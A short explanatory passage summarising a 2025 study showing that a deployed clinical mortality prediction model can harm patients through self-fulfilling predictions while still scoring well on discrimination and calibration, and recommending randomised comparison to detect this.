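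Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a deployed prediction model can harm patients while its discrimination and calibration look good, because its predictions change treatment. For example, if a mortality model wrongly gives a patient a 90% risk of death and doctors withdraw intensive treatment as a result, the patient is likely to die and the prediction will count as correct. A hospital can detect this harm only by comparing treatments and outcomes with and without the model, preferably in a randomised trial.
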